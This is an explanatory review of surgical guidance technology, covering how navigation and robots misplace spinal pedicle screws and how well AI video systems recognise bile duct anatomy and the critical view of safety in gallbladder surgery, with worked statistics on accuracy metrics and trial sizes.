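In a spinal fusion, the surgeon joins two or more vertebrae so that they heal into one piece of bone. Screws and rods hold the vertebrae still while they heal. The surgeon usually puts two pedicle screws in a vertebra, one on each side. Before placing each screw, the surgeon makes a pilot hole, which largely determines where the screw will go.

In the freehand technique, the surgeon finds the entry point from bony landmarks and pushes an awl or probe down the pedicle. The surgeon then feels the walls of the hole with a ball-tipped probe, checking for gaps where the hole has broken through the bone. Many surgeons also take X-rays as they work (fluoroscopy), and most comparisons count this as freehand. With navigation, the surgeon makes the same hole while watching the instrument's position on a CT scan, and can still feel the bone.

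With a robot, the surgeon plans each screw on the computer, and a mechanical arm moves a tube to the planned line and holds it there. The surgeon then drills through the tube, often working through a small cut in the skin, so the surgeon may not see the drill meet the bone.

Motov and Stienen (2025), in *Why navigation and robotics are not the standard for all spine surgery*, report a survey in which 49% of 424 surgeons used navigation at least occasionally and 18% used robots. Only about a tenth of those invited replied. Motov and Stienen recommend using these systems regularly without relying on them entirely, partly so that surgeons are prepared when the technology misleads them.

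### A margin of one millimeter

Researchers usually grade screws on CT with the Gertzbein-Robbins scale, which measures how far a screw has broken through the pedicle's outer layer of bone. Suppose a surgeon aims a 6 mm screw down the center of a pedicle that is 8 mm wide. There is 1 mm of bone on each side, so the grade depends on how far sideways the screw has moved at the pedicle's narrowest point:

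| Grade | Breach on CT | Sideways error in this pedicle |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Up to 1 mm |
| B | Less than 2 mm | 1 to 3 mm |
| C | 2 to 4 mm | 3 to 5 mm |
| D | 4 to 6 mm | 5 to 7 mm |
| E | 6 mm or more | 7 mm or more |

Most papers count grades A and B as acceptable.

The angle matters too. Over a length of 50 mm, a 3° error displaces the tip of the screw by $50 \times \tan 3°$, or about 2.6 mm. The tip is then in the body of the vertebra, where there is more room. But even with a perfect entry point, the same error uses up the 1 mm margin after 19 mm, where the screw may still be inside the pedicle. An entry point that is already 1 mm off in the same direction leaves no margin for any error in the angle.

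Real margins are often smaller. In *Efficacy of Navigation Systems With Smart Delivery Tools*, the median screw was 7 mm wide and the pedicles were typically 7.5 to 8 mm at their narrowest, leaving at most half a millimeter on each side. *Impact of a novel spine stabilization technique on intervertebral movement* gives widths of 4 to 5.5 mm for pedicles in the neck and 3.5 to 5 mm for those in much of the upper back. A 6 mm screw can't fit inside these. In very small pedicles, surgeons may use a thinner screw or plan a path that leaves the bone and re-enters it, so a breach on CT is not always a mistake.

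Registration error alone can use up most of the margin. The average registration error in *CT-Navigated Spinal Instrumentations* was 0.87 mm, and the screws deviated from the plan by more than this, so other sources of error must have contributed.

The scale has weaknesses. *Fully automated determination of robotic pedicle screw accuracy and precision* notes that metal blurs the scan around the screw, that observers may be biased and that there is no standard view for measuring a breach. The grade also leaves out the direction of the breach. A screw 3 mm too far inward enters the spinal canal, where the cord or nerve roots are, while one 3 mm too far outward may only grip the bone less firmly.

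### How screws go off course

The reference frame for spinal navigation is usually clamped to one vertebra or pinned to the pelvis, close to where the surgeon is working. Knocking it shifts every position shown on the display, as in brain surgery. A robot mounted on the patient or the table can also shift if its mount is loose.

The spine adds another difficulty because it is a chain of separate bones. The frame follows only the bone it is attached to, while the software treats the whole scanned section as rigid. If the surgeon presses on another vertebra, that vertebra can move without the display changing. The paper on spine stabilization cites screw deviations of about 3 to 6 mm from this cause. It also cites one study in which 18% of screws had severe breaches when surgeons registered the whole lumbar spine as a single piece. The drill can also push the vertebra away from the robot. Tsai,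 Tzou and colleagues (2017) call this the drawbridge effect in *Pedicle screw placement accuracy of bone-mounted miniature robot system*.

Software can also match the patient to the wrong vertebra. Neighboring vertebrae have similar shapes, so a surface match may fit well one level too high or too low. This happened five times in *Automatic image registration on intraoperative CBCT compared to Surface Matching registration*, particularly in the upper back. The screw could then sit fully inside the wrong pedicle and still receive a Gertzbein-Robbins grade of A. Counting the vertebrae on an X-ray would reveal the error.

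The drill can slip even when the registration is correct, which surgeons call skiving. The robot holds the tube on the planned line, but if the bone slopes steeply at the entry point, the drill slides downhill before it cuts in. Thick muscle pressing on the tube, a blunt drill or too much force makes this more likely. A robot that tracks only its own arm can't detect the slide, because the arm is still in the right place.

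Tsai and colleagues examined why they had to reposition guide wires, the thin wires over which some screws are inserted. Drilling errors contributed to 86% of cases, planning errors to 57%, and mounting and registration errors to 17% each. The categories overlap because a plan that starts on a slope makes the drill more likely to slip. The paper gives the number of repositioned wires as 49 in some places and 35 in others, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

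### Why one fault can misplace several screws

If the reference frame moves so that the guidance is 3 mm too far to the patient's left, every screw the surgeon places afterward will also be 3 mm too far left. In the example pedicle, each one will have a grade C breach. Screws on the patient's left side will be displaced outward, away from the spinal canal, but those on the right will be displaced toward it.

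Freehand errors are more independent because the surgeon finds each entry point separately. But a surgeon who misjudges how far a spine is rotated may repeat the mistake at every level. Skiving falls in between, because it depends on the bone at each entry point, but similar slopes tend to send the drill in similar directions.

In a hypothetical example, two techniques each misplace 2% of screws, and every patient has six. The first technique's errors are independent, while the second's all come from registration faults that misplace all six screws in a patient.

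| In 10,000 patients | Independent errors | Registration faults |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced screws | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Patients with at least one misplaced screw | About 1,140 | 200 |
| Patients with three or more | 1 or 2 | 200 |

Both techniques place 98% of screws accurately. The second affects far fewer patients, but each of them has six misplaced screws, some of which probably point toward the canal. Papers that report only a percentage of screws don't show this difference. They also tend to overstate the precision of their results, because six screws that share a registration aren't six independent tests of it.

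*Risk Factors of Screw Malposition in Robot-Assisted Cortical Bone Trajectory* (Nagata, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,344 robot-guided screws in 256 patients. The researchers noted during surgery whether each misplaced screw was due to skiving or to "shift", meaning the robot had moved relative to the patient after registration. Skiving misplaced 19 screws in 17 patients, and shift misplaced 14 screws in 10 patients. About 2.5% of screws were misplaced, but 10.5% of patients had at least one. If the 14 shifted screws had been scattered at random, nearly all of them would have been in different patients. The clustering is modest, perhaps because surgeons who noticed a shift corrected it before placing more screws.

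An error shared by all the screws is harder to notice by comparing them with each other. A freehand screw that points the wrong way may stand out from its neighbors on an X-ray, whereas six screws that are all 3 mm too far left still line up. But a surgeon who checks the first pilot hole against the bone can catch the fault before it affects the other five.

### The robot that did worse than freehand

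A 2012 randomized trial found that an early robot made screw placement less accurate. In *Accuracy of robot-assisted placement of lumbar and sacral pedicle screws*, Ringel, Stüer and colleagues compared freehand placement with SpineAssist, a miniature robot, for 298 screws in 60 patients who needed one or two segments of the lower spine stabilized. According to *Accuracy of pedicle screw placement comparing robot-assisted technology and the free-hand*, 85% of the robot-guided screws were well placed, compared with 93% of the freehand screws. Surgeons had to revise ten robot-guided screws during the operation, but only one freehand screw.

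The main suspected cause was skiving, in which the tube skids sideways on the bone. Ringel and colleagues reported that this could happen where the bone was steep, because the tube was not always firmly anchored. A surgeon working freehand can see the slope and flatten it or start somewhere else.

Later systems addressed this. The manufacturer's next robot, Renaissance, included a way to flatten the bone at the entry point, and newer systems have stiffer or more mobile arms and cameras that locate the arm relative to the patient. Many surgeons now use high-speed drills, which are less likely to slip. *Utility of a Navigated High-Speed Drill in Robotic-Assisted Screw Placement* cites a 2022 meta-analysis in which 97% of screws were acceptable with older robots and 99% with newer ones. But when the hospital in that paper added a navigated high-speed drill to its robot, the overall share of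 misplaced screws barely changed (from 2.4% to 2.0%), although accuracy improved for some types of screw.

High accuracy figures can also depend on which screws researchers count. Zhang, Fan and Hao (2019), in *Risk factors for robot-assisted spinal pedicle screw malposition*, planned 874 screws with the Renaissance robot:

| Outcome | Screws |
|---|---|
| Registration failed | 31 |
| Surgeon adjusted the path during the operation | 39 |
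| Grade C, D or E on CT after surgery | 45 |
| Grade A or B | 759 |

Without the first two rows, accuracy is 759 out of 804, or 94.4%. As a share of all the screws the surgeons meant to place with the robot, it is only 86.8%. A surgeon deciding whether to use a robot needs the second figure, because the first covers only the screws that the robot did place. Nineteen of the 31 registration failures were in two patients with congenital scoliosis, another example of one fault affecting many screws.

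Researchers still leave failures out of their accuracy figures. In *Robotic-assisted pedicle screw placement achieves high accuracy and narrows the experience gap*, a preclinical test from 2026, 97.6% of robot-guided screws and 93.8% of manual screws were acceptable, a difference that could be due to chance. The count omits a robot-guided screw that a surgeon removed during the test. Counting it as a failure would lower the robot's figure only to 96.9%, but in a clinical series with many such screws the effect could be as large as it was for Zhang and colleagues.

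### Does guidance help overall?

Guidance generally improves screw position, as measured on imaging. *Robot-assisted technique versus freehand technique for spine surgery*, a 2025 review of meta-analyses, found that 12 of 15 meta-analyses favored robots for placing screws completely inside the pedicle. Only seven of 12 favored robots for placing "clinically acceptable" screws, a standard that surgeons often meet without a robot. Most of the evidence had low certainty. *Robot-assisted spinal surgery*, a review from September 2026, concludes with moderate confidence that robots improve or preserve accuracy in many settings, but it does not conclude that every robot is better in every operation.

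Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of robot-assisted pedicle screw fixation*, randomized 70 patients to a newer robot or to fluoroscopy and analyzed the 66 who had surgery. On average, the guide pins were 0.86 mm from the planned line with the robot and 2.55 mm with fluoroscopy. The difference is large compared with a 1 mm margin. But these figures measure distance from a plan, not breaches of the bone, and the paper describes a computer plan only for the robot group. Surgeons using fluoroscopy might have chosen a slightly different path that was just as safe.

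Eleven of the 32 patients in the robot group and ten of the 34 in the fluoroscopy group had adverse events such as vomiting, fever and pneumonia. None of the events was a nerve injury from a screw. The trial was far too small to compare nerve injuries. If these occurred in 1% of patients without guidance and guidance halved the rate, a trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

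A breach on CT is a poor measure of harm to the patient. In *Posterior Cervical Fixation*, a 2026 series of mostly freehand neck operations, 12% of screws were out of position, but only 6% of patients had a clinical problem related to their screws, though these problems were about three times as common with malpositioned screws (14% versus 4.9% on CT-based data). In *A Retrospective Cohort Study Comparing Robot-Assisted and Conventional Fluoroscopy-Guided Pedicle Screw Placement*, 93% of robot-guided screws had the best grade, compared with 79% of fluoroscopy-guided screws, yet rates of revision surgery were similar.

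Reoperations are more common than nerve injuries and easier to count. Singh, Sylvain and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Image-Guided Screw Placement on Unexpected Return*, pooled 21 studies with 91,285 patients, of whom 8,743 had navigation or a robot. An odds ratio below 1 favors guidance:

| Reason for another operation | Navigation vs. freehand (95% CI) | Robot vs. freehand (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
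| A problem with the screws or other hardware | 0.51 (0.35–0.77) | 0.83 (0.35–2.00) |
| Another complication | 0.79 (0.55–1.15) | 1.10 (0.46–2.64) |
| Any unexpected return to surgery | 0.63 (0.51–0.77) | 0.96 (0.51–1.79) |

The odds ratio for hardware revision was 0.55 for navigation and robots combined, compared with freehand placement. Since 1.35% of freehand patients needed a revision, this would mean about six fewer revisions per 1,000 patients. The result makes sense because guidance should prevent misplaced screws, but it wouldn't obviously prevent other complications such as infection.

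However, the raw revision rates were almost the same, at 1.42% with guidance and 1.35% without. Singh and colleagues explain that the raw rates lump all patients together, while the meta-analysis compares patients within each study and then combines the results. Surgeons used guidance more often for deformities, injuries and long constructs, so the raw comparison probably makes guidance look worse than it is. But the pooled comparison can't fully correct for these differences. Only two of the 21 studies were randomized, most of the rest had a serious risk of bias, and follow-up averaged about half a year. The evidence for navigation is reasonably good, but the true reduction in revisions may be smaller than half. For robots, the confidence intervals are wide enough to include both substantial benefit and substantial harm.

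The strongest test would be in patients with deformed spines, where the pedicles are small and the landmarks unreliable. SPINAV, a randomized trial described in a published *Study protocol*, is designed to compare freehand placement, ordinary navigation and augmented reality in these patients.

### What exposed the errors

Guidance failures are more dangerous when the system appears to work. When registration fails outright, the surgeon knows it and places the screws another way. In *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1*, a British series from 2026, surgeons abandoned the robot in 5.1% of cases.

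*Limitations of current robot-assisted pedicle screw insertion systems*, by Wandvik, Greil and colleagues, reviews their hospital's first 100 operations with the Mazor X, a later robot from the maker of SpineAssist. They checked the screws on CT scans from the operating room and found 14 near misses, in which a screw deviated without injuring the patient, and one nerve injury from a misplaced screw. In five more cases, the surgeon abandoned the robot and placed the screw by hand. The causes included registration errors, movement of the spine after registration, and skiving. A team with more experience with the robot might do better.

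Two series of navigated screws show how much a scan during surgery can catch:

- In *Accuracy of pedicle screw placement using neuronavigation*, surgeons placed 1,704 navigated screws in 285 patients and revised 71 of them during the operation. Of those 71, 58 ended up in an excellent position. Only one patient needed a second operation for screws that the team had missed. There were two of them, which again suggests a shared cause.
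- In *High Accuracy and Safety of Intraoperative CT-Guided Navigation for Transpedicular Screw Placement*, a CT at the end of 27 repeat operations showed that six of 254 navigated screws were unacceptable. The surgeons replaced all six before finishing, and no patient had a nerve injury.

Ordinary X-rays are less reliable. In Zhang and colleagues' study, surgeons took front and side views of each guide wire and adjusted it if it looked wrong. They adjusted 39 paths, but CT after surgery showed that 45 other screws had breaches of 2 mm or more. If all 39 adjusted paths were wrong, the surgeons caught 39 out of 84, or just under half. This is one of the few estimates of how often practicing surgeons catch wrong guidance, but it is rough. Some of the adjusted paths may have been acceptable, and some of the 45 screws may have gone off course after the X-ray. The patients did well anyway, though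 two had leg pain from their screws that went away without surgery.

These missed screws are weak evidence of automation bias. The surgeons did look for contrary evidence, but a flat X-ray may not show a breach of 2 or 3 mm. Nobody recorded whether they had felt the drill slip or found a gap in the wall of the hole and continued anyway. The other series also classify errors by technical cause, so readers can learn little from them about what the surgeon noticed beforehand. A surgeon whose screw was listed under "registration error" could have had no warning or could have ignored several.

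Two of Tsai and colleagues' cases come closer to showing that surgeons overlooked evidence of an error. The team had used the wrong position on the robot's mounting platform, and the guide wires went in about one vertebra too high. Tsai and colleagues report "no problems during the operation" and say that a review of the records revealed the error, but they also count these wires among those repositioned during surgery. If the team didn't notice the error at the time, counting the vertebrae on the X-ray would probably have revealed it, but it isn't clear from the paper whether anyone did so.

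### Checks before, during and after drilling

The surgeon can check a spinal registration by touch before drilling. *Quantification of computational geometric congruence in surface-based registration* recommends touching the joints at the top and bottom of the vertebra with a sharp tracked pointer, then sliding the pointer across and along the bone while watching the display. The surgeon should check the vertebra that is about to receive the screw, because a perfect match on the vertebra that carries the reference frame doesn't show whether an adjacent one has moved.

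Navigation can also pass a check with an error large enough to cause a breach. In *Real-Time navigation calibration for pedicle screw placement in neurofibromatosis Type 1–associated scoliosis*, surgeons put a pin into each vertebra and compared its real position with the display before placing a screw. They accepted errors of up to 2 mm and 5°, correcting for small differences by hand. If the error was larger, they checked the equipment and rescanned if necessary. With a 6 mm screw in an 8 mm pedicle, an uncorrected 2 mm error would cause a breach, and a 5° error over 50 mm would move the tip another 4.4 mm. A check with these limits will catch a badly displaced frame, but the surgeon still has to probe the hole.

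Feeling the walls of the hole is a good check because it doesn't depend on registration, and neither does nerve monitoring. The team can pass a small current through a screw. If the muscles respond to an unusually low current, that suggests the screw is close to a nerve. Monitoring can miss a screw that has gone outward, away from the nerves.

A CT before closure is the most informative check, because it shows the screw and the bone in the same image and needs no registration to relate them. In *Clinical and Radiological Outcome of Posterior Cervical Fusion*, a scan during surgery detected all four severe breaches and 12 of the 13 moderate ones that appeared on a later CT. The scan takes time and exposes the patient to radiation, but it lets the surgeon move a bad screw while the wound is still open. The team needs to look at the new scan, because superimposing the planned screws on the old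 one would repeat the original error.

*Integrating navigation assistance for redirecting freehanded spinal instrumentation* describes a different order of work, in which the surgeon places all the screws freehand with nerve monitoring and the team then takes a CT. A resident and a senior surgeon independently decide which screws are misplaced, and the surgeon uses navigation only to redirect those. A registration fault can then affect only the few screws that need correction, but these must be checked again afterward. The method depends on surgeons who can place most screws well without guidance, a skill they may lose if they always rely on guidance.

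## Does AI that marks anatomy make gallbladder surgery safer?

No study has shown that AI reduces injuries in gallbladder surgery. In small experiments, surgeons who saw AI labels on video mostly moved toward safer choices, but none of those experiments deliberately included wrong labels. Expert reviewers disagreed with almost half of one recent model's predictions that it was safe to start clipping.

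### How surgeons mistake one duct for another

The gallbladder drains through the cystic duct into the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to clip and cut the cystic duct and the artery beside it but leave the main duct intact. Most surgeons now do this through small cuts while watching a video screen (laparoscopic cholecystectomy). In the typical severe injury, the surgeon mistakes the main duct for the cystic duct and cuts it. Patients may then need repeated operations, and some die.

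Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) review the field up to August 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. They put major bile duct injuries at about 0.15% to 0.36% of operations. They cite Way and colleagues (2003), who analysed 252 such injuries and concluded that the main cause was a visual illusion in 97% of cases, and only rarely poor technique. Inflammation, scarring, bleeding or too much pull on the gallbladder can make the main bile duct look like the cystic duct.

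The 97% figure is a judgment reviewers made knowing that each operation had ended in an injury. *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks* (Endo, Tokuyasu and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which specialists estimated that misidentified landmarks cause about 60% of injuries. Misidentification is the leading cause by both figures.

Way and colleagues also found that surgeons did not correct themselves even after noticing irregularities, according to *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury*. For example, a surgeon who is sure they have found the cystic duct may dismiss an unexpected extra tube as a harmless variation. A surgeon may explain away a mismatch with a navigation display in much the same way, but in the duct example the mistaken belief comes from the surgeon rather than from automation.

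### The critical view of safety

Strasberg and colleagues proposed the critical view of safety in 1995 to prevent this mistake. Before clipping anything, the surgeon should meet three criteria:

- The hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the main duct and the underside of the liver, is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is separated from the cystic plate, the layer that attaches it to the liver.
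- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

The main bile duct does not enter the gallbladder, so a surgeon who insists on seeing both the cystic duct and the cystic artery enter it should notice in time if they have mistaken the main duct for the cystic duct. Severe inflammation can make this view impossible or unsafe to achieve. The surgeon should then change plan, for instance by removing only part of the gallbladder.

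The best argument for an independent check is that surgeons often believe they have achieved the critical view of safety when they haven't. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, cite a study by Nijssen and colleagues in which operative notes recorded the view in 72% of cases, but video review confirmed it in only 35.2%. Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge*, report that surgeons could achieve it in 90% to 95% of operations but often do so in only 10% to 15%.

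### How the AI reads the video

One type of system colors the tissue in the surgical video. GoNoGoNet, the best-known example, assigns each pixel of every frame to a safe "Go" zone, a dangerous "No-Go" zone or neither. Four experienced surgeons drew the zones used to train it.

Another type checks whether the surgeon has achieved the critical view. DeepCVS, an early example, scores the three criteria separately. Many of these systems outline the anatomy first and use the outlines to score the criteria, while some newer ones score the whole image directly.

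In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) tested a system whose network estimates a probability for each of the three criteria every second. The software then multiplies the three probabilities to get a score. If they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the score is about 0.4, so one doubtful criterion is enough to keep it low. The system confirms the view once the score has stayed above a threshold for three seconds.

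### How experts make the labels, and how often they disagree

The AI learns from surgeons' opinions because nobody can look up the correct answer for a video frame. Before 2025, each laboratory largely set its own standard, and the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) organized a competition partly to fix this. Alapatt and colleagues report that the organizers collected 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries. Each video covers the 90 seconds before the surgeon applied the first clip.

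Candidate raters studied a written protocol and then took an exam that required at least 75% agreement with expert ratings. Sixty-seven people reached the exam, 27 passed, and 20 became raters. Three raters judged each video, marking the criteria every five seconds and once for the video as a whole. The reference answer was the majority opinion on each criterion.

Even these raters disagreed on the overall verdict for 236 of the 700 training videos (34%). Of the 495 videos that failed by majority, 135 (27%) had a pass from one of the three raters. Ordinary surgeons probably disagree more, since the exam selected people who rated alike.

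Experts also outline the same anatomy differently. In one study that Cosma and colleagues cite, two annotators' outlines of the cystic duct and artery had an overlap score of 70%, where 100% would mean identical outlines. The model scored 65%, which was close to the limit of what those labels could measure.

### Performance at other hospitals

Results from the hospital that trained a model usually overstate how well it will work elsewhere. Cosma and colleagues report several older systems that developers tested in both settings. EndoDigest, one of these, finds the moment when the surgeon cuts the cystic duct and saves a clip for later review:

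| System and measure | Development data | Outside or multicenter data |
|---|---|---|
| GoNoGoNet, Go zone (F1 score) | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| GoNoGoNet, No-Go zone (F1 score) | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| EndoDigest, clips good enough to judge the critical view | 91% | 75% |

The F1 score measures how well the AI's zone overlaps the expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

In the more recent SAGES competition, the best entries reached a mean average precision of 0.69 on 300 test videos, compared with 0.59 for the baseline models. To calculate this measure, researchers rank frames by the AI's confidence and check how many of the top-ranked frames meet each criterion, so a score of 0.69 doesn't mean that the AI was right in 69% of operations. The test is broader than any earlier one, but at least 17 of the 18 countries in the test set also supplied training videos, so it doesn't show how the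 models would do in an entirely new setting. The organizers also left out operations in which the surgeon had abandoned the normal plan because it was unsafe.

Other datasets leave out hard cases too. Endo and colleagues excluded cases with severe inflammation or abnormal bile ducts from training because surgeons found them difficult to label. Sonoda and colleagues excluded cases with moderate or severe inflammation, and their external validation used a different surgeon's labels but videos from the same hospital. *The digital scalpel*, a commentary from August 2026, fairly complains that almost all the evidence comes from operations in which a good surgeon least needs help.

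Small structures are also still difficult for AI to mark. *CasCVS-Net* (2026) reports that the cystic plate and the hepatocystic triangle are particularly hard to locate and outline, and two of the three criteria depend on them.

### How a good score can hide a green patch over the duct

The usual overlap score, called Dice or F1, is

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where $A$ is the area the AI marked and $B$ the area the expert marked. The formula counts pixels and ignores what they show. In a made-up example, an expert marks a safe zone of 40,000 pixels in a frame of 400,000. The AI also marks 40,000 pixels, of which 36,000 are inside the expert's zone and 4,000 are on harmless tissue next to it. Now suppose that the AI also colors 600 pixels of the main bile duct green:

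| AI's safe zone | Dice | Pixels labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No green on the main duct | 0.900 | 98.0% |
| Extra green patch of 600 pixels on the main duct | 0.893 | 97.9% |
| Same total green area, but 600 of the 4,000 stray pixels are on the main duct | 0.900 | 98.0% |

A surgeon might cut at the extra patch, but if it appears in one frame out of 20, the average Dice score falls by only 0.0003, too little for a developer comparing two models to notice.

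Overall accuracy is even less informative, because most of the frame is background. In external validation, GoNoGoNet had an accuracy of 0.92 even though it found only 52% of the area that experts considered safe. Marking too much tissue as safe is more dangerous than missing safe tissue, which is mostly an inconvenience. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* reports a Go-zone precision of 48% for a later model of this kind, from 2024, so on average about half of the area the model marked as safe was outside the experts' safe zone. Much of that excess area may have been harmless, but precision doesn't measure how dangerous the errors were.

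Researchers could report how often a safe zone touches the main duct, for how many seconds, and whether an instrument was nearby. Those figures would be much more useful to a surgeon than average overlap.

### Where false confirmations occur

Averages cause a similar problem for systems that judge the critical view. Developers usually set the threshold so that the AI wrongly confirms no more than a chosen share of inadequate views, such as 10%. Xiang and colleagues showed that these errors are not spread evenly. All three researchers are affiliated with a medical technology company, and two have no other affiliation, but they fixed their main analysis before downloading the test labels.

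On the SAGES test videos, the main model wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 inadequate views (10.5%), close to the intended error rate. It confirmed 17 of the 199 views that all three raters had failed (8.5%) and 8 of the 39 that only two had failed (20.5%). In five of those eight, the missing criterion was "two and only two structures", which guards most directly against misidentifying the duct.

Disputed videos look more like adequate ones, so they tend to get higher scores. A better model could make more errors on them, because the developer can lower the threshold until the overall error rate reaches the permitted level, and the added errors fall on the disputed videos. For example, if 27% of inadequate views are disputed and the overall error rate stays at 10%, cutting errors on the clear cases from 6% to 3% raises the rate on disputed ones from 21% to 29%.

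The evidence for this last effect is weaker than the mathematics. Xiang and colleagues' second model was less accurate overall but confirmed more of the disputed videos (12 of 39), and with only 39 videos, all of these rates are imprecise. The AI may also be right and the panel wrong. However, Xiang and colleagues estimate that for a model about as accurate as theirs, a majority of all 20 raters would reject 56% of the disputed videos that it confirms. That estimate depends on a statistical model of the raters, but if it is roughly right, many of these confirmations are mistakes.

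The test results also show what a surgeon would see:

| AI's output | Adequate view | Inadequate view | Share of outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 29 | 25 | 54% |
| Not confirmed | 33 | 213 | 87% |

A stricter threshold reduced false confirmations to 7, 2 of them on disputed videos. But the AI then confirmed only 8 adequate views, so almost half of its confirmations were still wrong.

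The AI is more reliable when it does not confirm the view, but this happens in 82% of operations. All of these videos ended with the surgeon placing a clip, and very few surgeons would have injured the duct. Even if every injury followed an inadequate view, an injury rate of 0.3% would mean roughly one injury for every 260 inadequate views. Surgeons would soon learn that they can proceed without the AI's confirmation and see no obvious consequence.

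### Experiments with surgeons

Endo and colleagues showed four beginners and four experts 20 short videos from other hospitals, taken just before the surgeon first cut into the tissue over the ducts. Each participant drew where the main duct and the cystic duct ran, then watched the same video with AI labels and could change the drawing. They changed 43 of 160 drawings (27%). A panel of four surgeons judged 30 of the changes safer and one, by a beginner, more dangerous. The other 12 made no difference to where it would be safe to cut. The panel judged 77% of the experts' changes safer, compared with 62% of the beginners'.

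The AI performed poorly, with a Dice score of 0.208 for the cystic duct on its own test images. The labels may have helped mainly by prompting people to look again. No group watched the video a second time without labels, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The panel also counted a change as safer if it moved the main duct's outline toward the gallbladder. Such a change makes a surgeon more cautious, but it doesn't show that the new outline was closer to the real duct.

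Sonoda and colleagues gave ten trainees questions about short videos, half with AI labels and half without. The share who correctly judged whether a cutting point was safe rose from 58% to 90%, and the share who recognized the edge of the gallbladder rose from 70% to 92%. (The paper's discussion gives the unaided scores as 64% and 62%, without explaining the discrepancy.) The AI highlighted a zone where surgeons should take care, and the question about safety was essentially whether the cutting point was on the correct side of it. The result shows that trainees can read a mostly correct overlay, but it gives little information about how they would handle a wrong one.

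That system shows its danger zone in green, but GoNoGoNet uses green for tissue that is safe to cut. This difference could be dangerous when a surgeon moves between hospitals.

In *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023) ran GoNoGoNet on videos of past operations. According to Cosma and colleagues, surgeons in 11 operations with a bile duct injury worked outside the Go zone, the area the AI marks as safe, more often than surgeons in 11 operations without one. But some of the movements that caused the injuries were in Go zones, and others were in No-Go zones or unmarked tissue. So in at least one of these operations, the display could have marked the tissue as safe while the surgeon was injuring the duct.

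### Live operations and trials

Surgeons have also used AI during real operations. *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes an early series of ten operations in which surgeons watched the normal picture on one monitor and the AI's labels on another, with a delay of 0.09 seconds. The series showed that the system was fast enough, and the surgeons found it useful.

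Two later series, each of 40 planned operations, reported nearly perfect recognition of the critical view. In the first, the AI and three blinded surgeons agreed that the view was achieved every time, so a program that always output "yes" would have done equally well. In the second, the AI confirmed 33 of the 34 views that the operating surgeons reported achieving and none of the six that they reported not achieving. With only six negative cases, the true rate at which the AI correctly rejects an inadequate view could be as low as 54%. The surgeons' own opinion was also the reference, which is a bigger problem because the AI is meant to catch surgeons who wrongly believe they have the view.

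The most encouraging results come from feedback given outside the operation. In a randomized trial with 18 surgeons from ten hospitals, AI-supported coaching increased how often they achieved the critical view. The 2025 systematic review reports a rise from 11% to 78% in what appears to be the same trial. At three hospitals that introduced a review system called SurgSmart, 15 of 18 surgeons improved their scores, but there was no control group. Coaching also can't mislead a surgeon during an operation, because the surgeon and the coach have time to reject a bad label.

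A randomized trial of live guidance is under way in Toronto. It involves 10 surgeons or fellows and 50 patients, according to Veeva's registry listing, *AI and safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. The surgeons and fellows in the AI group each see GoNoGoNet's zones and feedback on the critical view during five operations. The main outcome, according to FindATrial's *AI to improve safety during laparoscopic gallbladder removal*, is whether they achieve the critical view, which experts will judge from video without knowing who had AI. The trial was due to finish collecting its main data in June 2026. It has so few surgeons that one unusually careful surgeon could noticeably change a group's result. Cosma and colleagues, who searched until 15 August 2026, found no completed trial that randomized patients or surgical teams and measured clinical outcomes.

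None of these studies reports deliberately showing surgeons wrong labels, as researchers did in mammogram studies. Endo and colleagues' labels must often have been inaccurate, but the paper doesn't report how often participants followed the inaccurate ones. Cosma and colleagues recommend that future studies measure how surgeons recover from model failures. Repeating Endo's experiment with some changes would be an inexpensive start. The researchers could move the cystic duct label onto the main duct in some videos, show other videos twice without labels, and count how often participants change their answers for better or worse.

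### Why injury rates are hard to test

Even a very effective AI would be hard to prove effective, because injuries are rare. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the injury rates without and with AI. For a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a fall from 0.3% to 0.15%, $n$ is about 15,600, or more than 31,000 patients in total. That is about a quarter of all the laparoscopic gallbladder removals in Japan in 2023. The whole result would depend on roughly 47 injuries in one group and 23 in the other.

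The number of patients needed is probably larger. A trial would normally assign AI to surgeons or hospitals instead of individual patients, and patients of the same surgeon have related outcomes. If each surgeon did 100 operations and the correlation between their patients' outcomes were just 0.01, the trial would need about twice as many patients.

Harm would also be hard to detect. If AI doubled the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.6%, a trial would still need about 7,800 patients per group to detect the increase. At a rate of 0.3%, the expected number of injuries among the Toronto trial's 50 patients is 0.15, so finding none would be almost no evidence of safety.

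A trial that measures how often surgeons achieve the critical view can be much smaller. Detecting a rise from 35% to 50% takes about 170 patients per group, before adjusting for differences between surgeons. Such a trial is a reasonable first step, but it could miss a rare and serious failure. AI could improve the average by prompting most surgeons to clear more tissue, but also reassure a few who were about to cut the wrong duct.

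### Does AI interrupt a mistake or confirm it?

Way's findings suggest that a surgeon under an illusion interprets each new sight to fit it. AI might interrupt this process because its markings don't depend on the surgeon's expectations. In Endo's experiment, most of the relevant changes were in the safer direction, even among experts.

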